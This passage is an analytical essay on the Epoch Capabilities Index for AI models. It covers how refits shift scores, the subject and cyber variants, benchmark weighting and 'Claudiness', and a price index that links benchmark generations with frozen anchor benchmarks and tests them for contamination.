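| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.2 | 146.2 | 146.2 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 152.0 | 153.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 152.9 | 150.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 154.0 | 153.4 |

Most of the change happened between the first two tables. The gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 shrank from 5.8 points to 3.2, and later to 2.9. In the autumn, Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly four points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. By July, Gemini was slightly behind, although its score had hardly changed.

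Combining the reasoning settings probably explains part of this, because it gave models like o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the best of several results. New results must also have contributed, because Kimi K2 rose by 5.5 points and has no separate settings in either table. The December fit also included models from before 2023, which the regular index leaves out. Epoch AI found that adding them barely affected the ranking. Claude 3 Haiku moved the most, by five places, and the third-largest move was a single place.

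Scores changed much less after December. Across 40 models that appear in both later tables, the median change was 0.4 points, even though the index gained more than ten benchmarks between the two tables. Eleven of the 40 moved by more than a point, and the largest change was a 2.5-point rise for Claude Haiku 4.5. So "slightly" fairly describes a typical refit, but not the change in late 2025.

New models' scores tend to be less stable. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both came out in December 2025, shortly before that month's table. Gemini 3 Flash was 0.9 points ahead in that table, but by July it was 3.0 points behind. Both models' later scores fell within their December uncertainty intervals, which were each about seven or eight points wide.

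In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro, and that no Anthropic model had led since 2024. A few weeks later, a similar reversal put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead in Epoch AI's July table, with 161.29 points to Claude Fable 5's 161.00. Because GPT-5.5 Pro was the older model, Epoch AI's new history of the index's leaders showed it still in first place, and Claude Fable 5 as never having led.

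Seven benchmarks joined the index during those weeks, and Epoch AI had promised FrontierMath v2 results for both Claude Fable 5 and the GPT Pro models. The available figures don't show which change was responsible. The two models' intervals overlapped almost entirely (158.2 to 169.2 and 158.4 to 170.3), so neither ranking was well supported. Epoch AI says its history of leaders counts any increase as a change at the top and uses current estimates instead of the scores published at the time. By September, Claude Fable 5 had risen again, to 162.5.

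GPT-6 Astra's score moved further. Lee put it at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the November issue of *The Epoch Brief* that announced Claude Fable 5.2's record gave it as 169. Both figures are rounded, so the rise was between two and four points.

Lee's breakdown suggests that the switch to the Bayesian fit could have raised GPT-6 Astra's overall score by giving mathematics more weight. The model had 170 on mathematics alone but 164 on software engineering, so its overall score depends heavily on how much weight the fit gives each subject. The switch changed those weights, but good results on benchmarks that Epoch AI added later would also have raised the score.

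A small revision can change a rounded score. Claude Fable 5.2's record was first reported as 174, while the Epoch AI page from late 2026 lists the highest score of any model as 173. A change from 173.6 to 173.4 would be enough to produce that difference.

The uncertainty intervals have been less stable than the scores. o3 scored 147.1 both in July and on 1 September, but its interval narrowed from 144.4–153.0 to 145.3–148.5. The July table also gives GPT-5 an interval, from 147.3 to 156.3, which would be impossible if every resampled fit had put GPT-5 at 150. The July intervals evidently included uncertainty about the anchor, whereas the September ones passed that uncertainty on to the other models. The two widths therefore measure different quantities, and the narrowing doesn't by itself show that Epoch AI had learned more about o3.

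### When others rely on the number

On Manifold, a site where users bet play money on future events, the market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* divides the possible answers into five-point brackets. The index had 37 benchmarks when the market's description was written. If Epoch AI changes its method, scale or benchmarks, the market uses the official scores at the end of the year. If the scores no longer mean the same thing, the forecaster Eli Lifland, who settles the market, may adjust them or declare the outcome ambiguous.

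This rule clearly makes ordinary refits part of the bet. A record of 174 falls in the bracket from 170 up to 175. An upward revision of a little over a point could move the outcome into the next bracket without any new model, so someone who predicted AI progress correctly could still lose.

A change of anchors would be easier to handle than a refit. If Epoch AI changed only the anchors, Lifland could convert the new scores back exactly with the linear formula, given two models' scores on both scales. No formula can undo a refit with different benchmarks, so he would need Epoch AI to run the old version of the index on the new models.

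Researchers face the opposite problem, since they want their published results to stay the same. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the language models evaluated in academic papers were behind the best ones available at the time. They searched 112,303 records, kept 18,574 papers, and could calculate a gap for 12,668 of them. The median gap was 10.45 ECI points, and it was growing by about four points a year.

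The audit uses a frozen set of scores for about 165 models, with GPT-5 at 150, so it is repeatable and refits don't change its results. Repeating it with current scores could give different results, because refits can change those scores. Gringras and Salahshoor note that the median gap is 1.3 times the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. That distance is 7.9 points in their data, 8.3 in Epoch AI's December 2025 table and 7.8 in the July 2026 table. Comparing one gap with another, as they do, is safer than quoting points alone.

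Their main conclusion, that most papers test models well behind the frontier, does not depend on shifts this small. They also check their results against Chatbot Arena ratings and the Artificial Analysis index. The test dates are a more serious source of uncertainty. For the 746 papers that state when they tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap is only 3.5 points.

The audit also uses a threshold of 12 points, and fixed cut-offs like this are more sensitive to revisions than medians. For example, a paper that tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o in January 2025, when o1 was the leading model, would be under the threshold with the autumn 2025 scores, which put the gap between the two models at 11.7 points. It would be over the threshold with the December and July scores, which put the gap at 12.5 and 13.5 points.

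A published ECI score should therefore come with its date and the version of the data and method behind it. The date alone lets a reader find other scores from the same fit. With a saved copy of the input scores, anyone could also rebuild the fit, since Epoch AI publishes its code. They could then add the new benchmarks, corrections and method changes one by one to see which moved a model such as GPT-6 Astra. This doesn't make an early estimate more accurate, but it keeps readers from mistaking a revision for progress. For example, subtracting GPT-6 Astra's earlier score of 166 from Claude Fable 5.2's 174 makes the record appear to have risen by eight points. The rise is five points in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, which gives scores for both models.

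## How users can test other benchmarks and weights

When Epoch AI launched the ECI in autumn 2025, it said it planned to let users choose their own subset of benchmarks. This would let anyone who disagreed with its selection see the re-based scores.

Epoch AI has since released most of what this requires. Its *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) links to the Domain-specific ECI Explorer, an online tool that shows separate scores for software engineering and math and lets users design their own variant of the index. Epoch AI notes that the code for the index is public, and its *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks users could choose from.

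The subject scores keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, and custom variants presumably do the same. Benchmarks that a user leaves out still influence the result indirectly, because they helped determine the difficulties of the remaining ones. To remove that influence, the user has to run the code and refit the model on the smaller set. The subset then needs enough models in common to connect its benchmarks, and informative scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 to put the results on the index's usual scale. A subset of only the newest, hardest tests would give almost no information about Sonnet's ability, so the user would have to choose another anchor and compare rankings or relative gaps with the published ones.

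### Scores for mathematics and software engineering

To calculate a mathematics score, Epoch AI re-estimates the models' capabilities using only their mathematics results. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, this step minimises squared errors, as the general index did before it switched to a Bayesian fit. A subject score therefore combines benchmark difficulties and slopes from the Bayesian fit with capabilities from the older method. A model needs results on at least two benchmarks in the subject to get a score.

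Suppose a model has a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155. Epoch AI explains that the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model with a general score of 160 would, but less well on other benchmarks. Two invented tests show what this means in percentages:

| Mathematics test | Expected score at 155 | Expected score at 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 150, slope 0.1 | 62% | 73% |
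| Difficulty 165, slope 0.2 | 12% | 27% |

A model that scores 73% and 27% gets a mathematics score of 160, whatever it scores on other benchmarks. Its general score of 155 already includes the mathematics results. If those results made up a quarter of the evidence, the other benchmarks alone would put the model at about 153.

With so few results per model, the uncertainty intervals need careful interpretation. Epoch AI takes about 1,000 draws of the difficulties and slopes from the general fit. For each draw, it resamples every model's results in the subject ten times, with replacement. If a model has only two results, one implying 150 and the other 170, about a quarter of the resamples contain only the first result and a quarter only the second, so the interval covers roughly the whole distance between them. But if the two results happen to agree, resampling them produces no spread, and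 the interval could be narrow by chance because it reflects only the uncertainty in the benchmarks.

The least-squares step also brings back a small penalty on capabilities far from zero on the raw scale. By Epoch AI's formula, with 264 models and 59 benchmarks, the penalty is about 0.00026 times the square of each capability, which is negligible for most models. For example, if a model scores 90% on two tests of difficulty 0 and slope 1, and has no other results, the penalty lowers its capability from 2.20 to 2.16. But if it scores 99% on both, its capability drops from 4.6 to about 3.6, because the expected score at 3.6 is still 97% and the lower value barely worsens the fit. The general index has no such penalty, so a model near the ceiling in mathematics could get a mathematics score that is too low. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 is already 100%, so this could affect leading models.

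### Why the scores can't compare progress between subjects

Epoch AI warns that the subject scores cannot show whether mathematics has improved faster than software engineering over the long run, because they all rise at the overall pace of the general index. This comes from keeping the difficulties and slopes fixed. Suppose three successive models have general capabilities of 0, 1 and 2 and get these scores:

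| General capability | Mathematics test | Coding test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 27% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% |

The general fit gives both tests a difficulty of 1, with a slope of 2 for mathematics and 1 for coding. Solving for capability with these values gives 0, 1 and 2 from the mathematics scores and the same from the coding scores. Yet with each new model, the odds of success rose about sevenfold in mathematics and less than threefold in coding.

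Mathematical ability may really have grown faster, or the mathematics questions may be more alike in difficulty, so that models that can solve some of them can soon solve most. Both explanations produce the same scores, and the slope accounts for the difference in either case.

A sudden change in one model is easier to see because one model has little effect on the slopes. If a fourth model did much better in mathematics than its general capability predicts, its mathematics score would stand out. If all later models showed the same improvement, future refits would gradually absorb it into the difficulties and slopes. Epoch AI therefore considers the scores suitable for detecting one-off jumps, or a family of models going from weak to strong in a subject relative to its general level.

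### "Claudiness"

Different subsets of benchmarks would give the same ranking if models differed only in general capability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tests how close that assumption is to the truth using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for the most variation between models. The analysis covers benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. Epoch AI estimated missing scores from the five most similar models.

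The first component accounts for about half the variation. Its listed weights are all positive and lie between 0.19 and 0.30, so it is close to a plain average and represents general capability. The second component is much smaller, and these are its largest weights:

| Benchmark | Weight | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | 0.42 | Office tasks |
| OSUniverse | 0.37 | Computer use |
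| OSWorld | 0.35 | Computer use |
| Factorio Learning Environment | 0.33 | Building factories in a game |
| VideoMME | −0.35 | Video |
| VPCT | −0.28 | Physics problems in pictures |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | −0.26 | Mathematics |

A high value means that a model is better at acting as an agent, and worse at vision and mathematics, than its general level suggests. The five models with the highest values are all Claude models, hence the name, and the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI.

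Epoch AI describes the second component as only borderline significant compared with components found in random data of the same shape. Estimating missing scores from similar models may also have strengthened it, because a missing Claude score could be based partly on other Claude models. But the subject scores show a similar pattern. Epoch AI found that Claude's advantage in software engineering held across most generations, while its gap in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores.

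Selecting agentic benchmarks will therefore tend to raise Claude models' rankings, while selecting vision or advanced mathematics benchmarks will tend to lower them. Most selections still produce broadly similar rankings. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, not much higher than the 0.68 between categories. Statistical models with four separate skills, like the one mentioned earlier, allow for more kinds of disagreement.

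Whether this agreement will last depends on its cause. Epoch AI considers two possibilities. One underlying ability may drive performance on all the tests, in which case the choice of subset should continue to matter little. Or developers may be improving many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. A developer that stopped investing in one ability would then fall behind on it, and the choice of benchmarks would matter more. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the second possibility.

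### Pinning the anchors in every subject

The ECI's two anchors are near opposite ends of the second component. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the second most Claude-like model in the analysis, and GPT-5 is the least. This matters because Epoch AI says it rescales its subject scores so that Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. If it does this separately for each subject, neither anchor can appear stronger in one subject than in another.

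The rescaling would also distort other models' scores. Here are invented figures for the level at which three models perform in each subject before the anchors go back to 130 and 150:

| | Sonnet | GPT-5 | Model X | X after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 133 | 149 | 165 | 170 |
| Mathematics | 127 | 152 | 165 | 160.4 |

Model X is equally good at both subjects, but after rescaling it seems almost ten points better at software engineering. The anchors are 16 points apart in software engineering and 25 points apart in mathematics, so the conversion stretches the software engineering scale and compresses the mathematics scale.

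Anyone can check this in the Explorer. If Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150 in both subjects, Epoch AI has reset the scale for each subject. The alternative is to convert every subject's scores with the constants from the general fit, so that the two anchor models' scores could differ between subjects.

A reset would exaggerate the software scores of strong models from every company, so a Claude model's advantage in software is more convincing if other companies' models with similar general scores don't share it. The principal component analysis also found the Claude pattern, and it doesn't use the anchors, so a reset can't be the whole explanation.

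### The Cyber ECI

Cybersecurity needed a different procedure because the general index has almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the general data and refits everything with the older least-squares method. It then holds the resulting difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates capabilities from the cyber results alone.

The general scores shown beside the Cyber ECI still come from the published Bayesian fit, so a gap between a model's cyber and general scores may partly reflect the difference between the two fits. The cyber fit may also lag behind updates to the general index. Some models, such as an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, have a cyber score but no general score.

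The first version, from June 2026, drew on about fifteen sources. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes how Epoch AI prepared them, which involved many decisions that a user choosing a new subset would also have to make. Some results count a success on the first attempt, while others allow 8, 12 or 16 attempts. A latent-scale model can handle this difference between benchmarks, since more attempts make a benchmark easier, but all models on the same benchmark must have the same number of attempts. OpenAI changed the setup of one set of hacking challenges between o3 and GPT-5, so Epoch AI kept the old and new results separate.

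Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest achievable score on some tests. In ExploitGym, models try to take control of software through known vulnerabilities, but the benchmark's creators thought that only 60–70% of the vulnerabilities allowed this. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score, so a result of 32.5% becomes 50%. It found that any ceiling of 50% or more led to similar conclusions.

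The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, supplied six of the benchmarks. Its hacking challenges come in four levels of difficulty, and Epoch AI entered each level as a separate benchmark. Epoch AI also considered entering each of the 41 software vulnerabilities in ExploitBench separately, but used their average instead. In an unweighted fit, separate entries would have given ExploitBench 41 scores per model instead of one.

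### Hidden weights

An index with no stated weights still weights its benchmarks implicitly. Ho and colleagues pointed out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence. Suppose a model has results on two equally informative tests, and the first implies a capability of 150 and the second 160. The least-squares fit puts the model's capability at about 155. If the publisher splits the second test in two, the three results imply 150, 160 and 160, and the estimate rises to 156.7. Giving each half a weight of 0.5 would bring it back to 155.

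The general index contains several related pairs, such as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and Epoch AI lists Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4 of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks. The benchmarks in each pair differ in difficulty, but a model that happens to suit one will often suit the other. A model tested on both parts of FrontierMath presumably meets the two-benchmark minimum for a mathematics score without a result on any other mathematics test.

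The Bayesian fit reduces this problem for small tests. Splitting a test of 100 questions into two tests of 50 makes each half noisier, and the fit gives noisier benchmarks less weight. If chance were the only source of scatter, the two halves together would count as much as the whole. But scores on a test as large as MMLU scatter mostly because some models are better at that kind of question than others, not because of chance, and both halves would share that scatter. The fit would treat the halves as independent evidence, so splitting MMLU would still almost double its influence.

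A benchmark's influence also depends on the model's score. In a least-squares fit, a result near the middle of the curve pulls much harder on a model's capability than one near the end. For benchmarks with the same slope, the formula gives these relative influences:

| Model's score | Influence compared with a score of 50% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.13 |
| 98% | 0.006 |

So a benchmark can be important for a weak model and nearly irrelevant for a strong one. Influence falls more gradually in the Bayesian fit, because the expected scatter also shrinks near the ends of the score range. With a noise level of 0.1, a score of 90% has about 40% as much influence as a score of 50%.

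### Setting the weights openly

Ho and colleagues suggest that users could give more weight to benchmarks they find reliable or relevant to their own work. This takes one extra factor in the least-squares objective. The fit then minimises

sum of w_b × (observed score − expected score)² + penalty

where the sum runs over every available pair of model and benchmark, and w_b is the weight of benchmark b. A weight of 0 removes a benchmark, 1 leaves it as it was and 2 has the same effect as entering it twice. With all the weights at 1, the formula is the original one.

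Users can keep the difficulties and slopes fixed, as in the subject scores, or estimate them again. In a full refit, doubling the weight of coding benchmarks changes what "capability" means, because the models' positions follow their coding results more closely. The refit also adjusts the difficulties of all the other benchmarks to fit those new positions. A benchmark's weight has almost no direct effect on its own difficulty, because multiplying all of its errors by the same number doesn't change which difficulty minimizes them.

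Missing results make it harder to choose weights. Suppose a user wants coding and mathematics to count equally, and a model has six coding results and two mathematics results. Weights of 1/6 for each coding result and 1/2 for each mathematics result give each subject a total of 1. If another model has only two results in each subject, the same weights give mathematics three times the weight of coding. The user has to set the weights separately for each model or accept that the balance differs between models.

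Even then, equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. If the model scores 98% on the mathematics tests and 50% on the coding tests, the coding results will almost entirely determine its position. In a weighted average, such as the Artificial Analysis index, ten extra points in a category with a weight of 25% always add 2.5 points to the total. This makes an average easier to adapt to a particular purpose. *Benchmark Smarter*, a guide to the model-testing tool EvalScope, recommends that companies build their own index this way and weight each capability by how much they use it. But the average needs a result for every model on every test.

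### Do developers' favourite benchmarks flatter their models?

Benchmarks that developers advertise deserve special suspicion, because developers choose which results to publicize and may train their models to do well on those benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested whether models seem more capable on advertised benchmarks than on others. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight major developers had ever publicly reported a score on it.

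The advertised benchmarks tend to be older and easier, so the researchers used only the nine created in 2024 or later, including SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and FrontierMath. They compared these with the ten unadvertised benchmarks that had results for the most models.

Separate fits of the two groups would each have their own arbitrary origin and unit, so they need a shared anchor, but each benchmark belongs to only one group. Ho and colleagues therefore added one benchmark to the other group as well, used it as the anchor for both fits and compared the models' capabilities. They repeated this with each benchmark in turn and averaged the results. (The paper refers to 20 anchors, although nine and ten make 19.)

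Models scored 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks. At the study's rate of 0.55 units a year, this is about a fifth of a year's progress, although the paper's figure is a sixth. The difference is roughly three ECI points under the illustrative conversion used earlier.

To test whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers randomly split the benchmarks into two equal groups, again with a shared anchor, and repeated this 100 times for each anchor. The p-value is the share of random splits that produced a difference at least as large as the real one. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the result is not statistically significant. Two arbitrary halves of the recent benchmarks can easily disagree by about three ECI points, so chance alone could explain a shift of that size when a user changes the benchmarks in a custom index.

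The test is weak evidence that developers aren't training for benchmarks. With 19 benchmarks, only a large effect would stand out from chance. The two groups also cover different subjects. Five of the nine advertised benchmarks test coding or mathematics, while the unadvertised ones include identifying where photographs were taken, creative writing and computer-aided design. A real difference could therefore come from what developers consider important, even if none of them tried to inflate scores.

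The formula also can't detect a boost that all models share. If training on similar material raised every model's log-odds by 0.5 on all the advertised benchmarks, the fit would make those benchmarks 0.5 easier (at a slope of 1) and leave the capabilities unchanged. The formula can detect only differences between models, and averaging over all models partly cancels those. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than proprietary ones. Comparing the two kinds of model on each group of benchmarks would test that better than the overall average.

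### Random weights

People who build composite indicators, such as country rankings, have a standard way to check whether the choice of weights matters, and it also works for AI models. They draw many random sets of weights, recompute the index for each set and report the range of ranks each country receives.

Take three models with scores in three subjects. With equal weights, model X averages 76, Y averages 75 and Z averages 65. Now draw the weights at random, with every combination that adds up to 100% equally likely:

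| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 60 | 78 | 57% | 38% | 5% |
| Y | 70 | 80 | 75 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Z | 60 | 65 | 70 | 0% | 5% | 95% |

X leads with equal weights, but Y leads in 43% of the draws, so the order of the top two depends largely on which weights the user chooses. Y beats Z in every subject, so it ranks above Z under any weights. X is the only model that can finish anywhere from first to third. It falls to third, behind Z, when the weight on coding is high enough.

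The ranges depend on which weights the user considers reasonable. If every subject must have at least 20% of the weight, X leads in 63% of the draws and Z is always last. A publisher should therefore report the permitted weights along with the ranks.

On a latent scale, the user would draw new values of w_b, refit the model and record the ranks each time. A least-squares fit takes seconds, so a thousand draws are feasible on an ordinary computer. If the user fixes Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every draw, their scores won't move, but their ranks can still change as other models pass them. Ho and colleagues ran a simple version of this check when they removed benchmarks at random, which made every weight either 0 or 1. They reported how much the rate of progress varied, but not how much the models' ranks did.

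Results from random weights depend on how the user has divided the benchmarks. If the user splits the mathematics test into two similar halves and draws weights for four tests instead of three, X leads in 78% of the draws instead of 57%. The models' answers are the same, but mathematics now gets half the weight on average.

Changing the weights also doesn't test the scores themselves. Suppose Y would have scored 70 on the coding test if its developer hadn't trained it on similar material. With Y's score at 70, X would lead in 74% of the draws, but no reweighting of the published scores could reveal this. And even if Z were much better than X and Y at understanding images, it would still finish last in 95% of the draws, because none of the tests includes an image.

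## How a price index links benchmark generations with fixed anchors

Random weights test only the models' ranks, but some uses of a capability scale also depend on how large the gaps between models are. One such use is in *The Price of Intelligence*, which Louis Yiven Zhu of the University of Oxford published in September 2026 and revised in November. Zhu wanted to measure how fast AI services become cheaper at constant quality, which required a number for each model's quality.

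### From capability gaps to price changes

Statistical agencies usually follow the price of each product over its life and chain the changes together. This works poorly for AI, because much of the improvement comes from new models that sell at old prices. By the agencies' method, AI prices fell by only 0.07 log points a year between January 2025 and July 2026. (A log point is a change of 1 in the natural logarithm, so this is a fall of about 7% a year.)

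Zhu instead fits a regression to the list prices of all the models on sale:

log(price) = constant + β × capability + month effect + error

Here β is the premium for one more unit of capability, and the month effects follow the price of a model whose capability stays the same. From one month to the next, the regression implies that

change in month effect = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

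If the models on sale improve while their average price stays the same, the month effect falls, and larger improvements on the capability scale make it fall further. Because the premium shrank over the period, Zhu estimates the regression in overlapping 13-month windows and links the monthly changes into one series. The resulting series falls by 0.51 log points a year, or about 40%.

The order of the models isn't enough, as an example shows. In January, model A costs $1 and model B costs $2. By June both have left the market, and a better model, C, costs $2. The table compares two capability scales that rank the three models identically.

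| | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of A, B and C | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 1.5 |
| What C would have cost at January prices | $4.00 | $2.83 |
| What C costs in June | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Fall in price at constant quality | 50% | 29% |

On both scales, the January price doubles with each unit of capability. C is two units above A on the first scale and one and a half on the second, so its $2 price is further below the January price for its capability on the first. The rank correlation between the scales is exactly 1, but the price fall, measured in logarithms, is twice as large on the first scale as on the second.

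The scale's origin and unit make no difference here. If the first scale had run 0, 2, 4, C would still have been worth $4 in January.

### Fitting the anchors first

Zhu builds the capability scale from 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks, taken from Epoch AI's database. The model is the logistic one again, with the scores in log-odds:

log-odds of score = slope × (capability − difficulty) + noise

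The index sets GPQA Diamond's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which fixes the origin and unit of the scale. The Rosetta Stone study used WinoGrande in the same way.

The estimation has two stages:

1. Zhu fits the formula to ten anchor benchmarks alone, using the 480 models with scores on them. This gives each anchor a slope and a difficulty.
2. He freezes those values and estimates everything else against them, namely the other 54 benchmarks and the capabilities of all 782 models.

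The remaining 302 models have no anchor score, so they connect to the scale only through other benchmarks.

Zhu avoids a joint fit like the ECI's, which estimates all of this at once, because recent benchmarks with few scores could distort the scale that connects old models to new ones. MindCube, for example, has only five scores.

In the earlier example of models P and Q, a new result for P caused the joint fit to raise test B's difficulty from 1.5 to 2.0, which moved Q from 2.5 to 3.0. If B is a frozen anchor, P's three results imply positions of 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so P moves to about 1.8, while B stays at 1.5 and Q at 2.5. New benchmarks can still change the position of a model tested on them, but they can't move the anchors.

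In educational testing, the two approaches are called fixed parameter calibration (freezing the anchors) and concurrent calibration (fitting the tests jointly). *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests* (Fischer, Rohm and colleagues, 2021) compared them on simulated school tests of 25 questions, three to nine of which were shared with the next test. Every fit with frozen anchors converged, but only 51% of the joint fits did. Freezing the anchors recovered the pupils' progress about as well as two other linking methods. But Fischer and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which freezing was more sensitive than its alternatives to questions that didn't fit the statistical model.

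Researchers have proposed frozen benchmark values for other purposes too. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) suggests linking the two versions of the Hugging Face leaderboard through the tasks they share from Big Bench, a large collection of tests. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) first fits all questions jointly, then freezes their values and re-estimates each model using only questions that at least one of the three best earlier models got wrong. This keeps old and new models on one scale even though the easy questions no longer count.

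### One noise level for every benchmark

Zhu gives all benchmarks the same noise level, 0.449 in log-odds. Estimating a separate level for each benchmark failed because a curve can fit a benchmark with only a few scores almost exactly, which shrinks the estimated noise towards zero and gives that benchmark almost unlimited weight. A beta distribution, which the ECI uses, failed for a similar reason. The ECI's Bayesian fit presumably avoids the problem because its priors make such extreme values unlikely.

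The shared noise level makes a score of 98% as informative as one of 50%, whereas the ECI's fit gives less weight to scores near either end of the scale. The typical standard error is 0.187 units in the least capable fifth of models and 0.084 in the most capable fifth, mainly because developers and leaderboards test the best models on more benchmarks. This difference in precision would be smaller if the fit accounted for the ceiling on benchmark scores.

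Scores at exactly 0% or 100% also need an adjustment, as they do in the ECI. Zhu moves the 89 such scores inwards by a tenth of a percentage point. Halving that amount changes the yearly price decline only from 0.50 to 0.49, so this choice matters little here. (The 0.50 comes from the full set of 500 priced models. The 0.51 comes from the 496 that remain on the scale when some anchors are missing.)

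### How the ten anchors qualified

An anchor has to connect old models to new ones and still separate the new ones. Zhu turned this into a rule with two conditions. A benchmark needs at least ten scores for models from before 1 July 2024 and ten for later models, and the later models' scores must have a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points. Ten benchmarks qualify:

| Anchor | Scores before July 2024 | Scores after | Spread of later scores | Main source of scores |
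|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 38 | 217 | 16 points | Epoch AI |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 21 | 209 | 30 points | Epoch AI |
| WeirdML | 10 | 151 | 19 points | Outside leaderboard |
| MMLU | 177 | 38 | 12 points | Developers |
| MATH Level 5 | 34 | 74 | 23 points | Epoch AI |
| WinoGrande | 126 | 11 | 11 points | Developers |
| ARC (school science, unrelated to ARC-AGI) | 123 | 10 | 22 points | Developers |
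| METR time horizons | 11 | 38 | 12 points | Outside leaderboard |
| HellaSwag | 97 | 10 | 13 points | Developers |
| GSM8K | 146 | 16 | 18 points | Developers |

Five of the ten anchors qualify with at most one score to spare. WinoGrande, for example, has 11 later scores and barely enough spread. If the minimum were 20 scores on each side, only GPQA Diamond, OTIS Mock AIME, MMLU and MATH Level 5 would remain as anchors, but the yearly price decline would change only from 0.50 to 0.48. The threshold therefore has little effect on the decline, presumably because the other six stay in the data as ordinary benchmarks.

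Testing specialists have a rule of thumb that two exams should share about 20% of their questions, and Fischer and colleagues recommend more when the questions fit the statistical model imperfectly. The ten anchors make up 16% of the 64 benchmarks but supply 34% of the scores. The rule comes from exams with hundreds of questions, so it's only a rough guide here.

### How a bad anchor spreads its error

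When an anchor is frozen, any defect in it passes to everything attached to it. Suppose an anchor has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and an old model scores 50%, which puts it at 0. A newer model's true capability is 1, so it should score 73%. But its developer trained it on text that included some of the test questions, so it scores 82%, which puts it at 1.5 on the scale.

The error then carries over to later benchmarks and models. If the newer model scores 50% on a recent benchmark, that benchmark gets a difficulty of 1.5 instead of 1. A third model that scores 73% on the recent benchmark is then rated 2.5 instead of 2, although its developer never trained it on test material. The estimated distance between generations is too large, so the price index falls too fast.

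A joint fit can have the same leak, but it can also revise the anchor when later evidence contradicts it. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a compromise for tests whose questions keep changing. The method fits each period separately, filters the shared questions, gives more weight to those with more answers, and then links the periods. It repeats the link for every posterior draw, so the final estimates include the uncertainty about the link, whereas freezing an anchor treats its difficulty as known.

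Another safeguard is to run both fixed and concurrent calibration and compare the results. *Establishing a common metric for patient-reported outcomes in cancer patients*, which links symptom questionnaires, does this and treats agreement between the two methods as a sign of a robust link. For the price index, the comparison would cover both the month effects and the models' ranks.

### Testing the anchors for differential functioning

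If an anchor measures all models in the same way, two equally capable models should have the same expected score on it, regardless of when they were released. If they don't, the anchor shows differential functioning. *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines this more generally as answers depending on the test-taker's group as well as on ability. Examiners check for it to find questions that are unfair to boys or girls, for instance.

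Zhu filed a plan for an audit of the scale after fixing the data and before estimating anything. The test adds a term for the release period to an anchor's formula:

log-odds of score = slope × (capability − difficulty − shift for later models) + noise

If the extra term improves the fit by more than chance would explain, the audit flags the anchor.

The main test for leaks compares models released before and after a benchmark, because only the later models could have trained on its questions. This comparison was possible for only three of the ten anchors. MMLU, WinoGrande, HellaSwag and other old benchmarks came out before nearly every model in the data, so there are too few earlier models to compare. Leaks are therefore hardest to check for on the benchmarks that anchor the early part of the scale.

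The plan also included a secondary test that divides models by calendar year of release, which could be run for nine anchors. This test is less specific because models from different years differ in more than whether they could have been trained on the questions.

Both tests need a correction for saturation. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's questions have wrong answer keys, so the highest achievable score is 95%. Models that would score 50% and 90% with a correct answer key get about 48% and 86%. A straight line through those two results, in log-odds, predicts about 96% for a stronger model that would score 98% with a correct key, but that model gets only 93%. Because the strongest models are mostly the newest, this shortfall would make the benchmark seem to have become harder for recent models.

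Zhu's ceiling control lets the line curve before the release period is added to the formula. This can remove a false alarm, as on ForecastBench, which is not one of the ten anchors, where the p-value rose from below 0.0001 to 0.89. The control can also reveal a difference that the ceiling had hidden. On OTIS Mock AIME, the p-value in the main test fell from 0.25 to below 0.0001.

These are the results with the control:

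| Anchors | Main test, by the benchmark's own release | Secondary test, by calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, WinoGrande, ARC, HellaSwag, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond | Too few earlier models | Flagged |
| OTIS Mock AIME, WeirdML | Flagged | Not flagged |
| METR time horizons | Flagged | Too few later models |
| MATH Level 5 | No earlier models | Not flagged |

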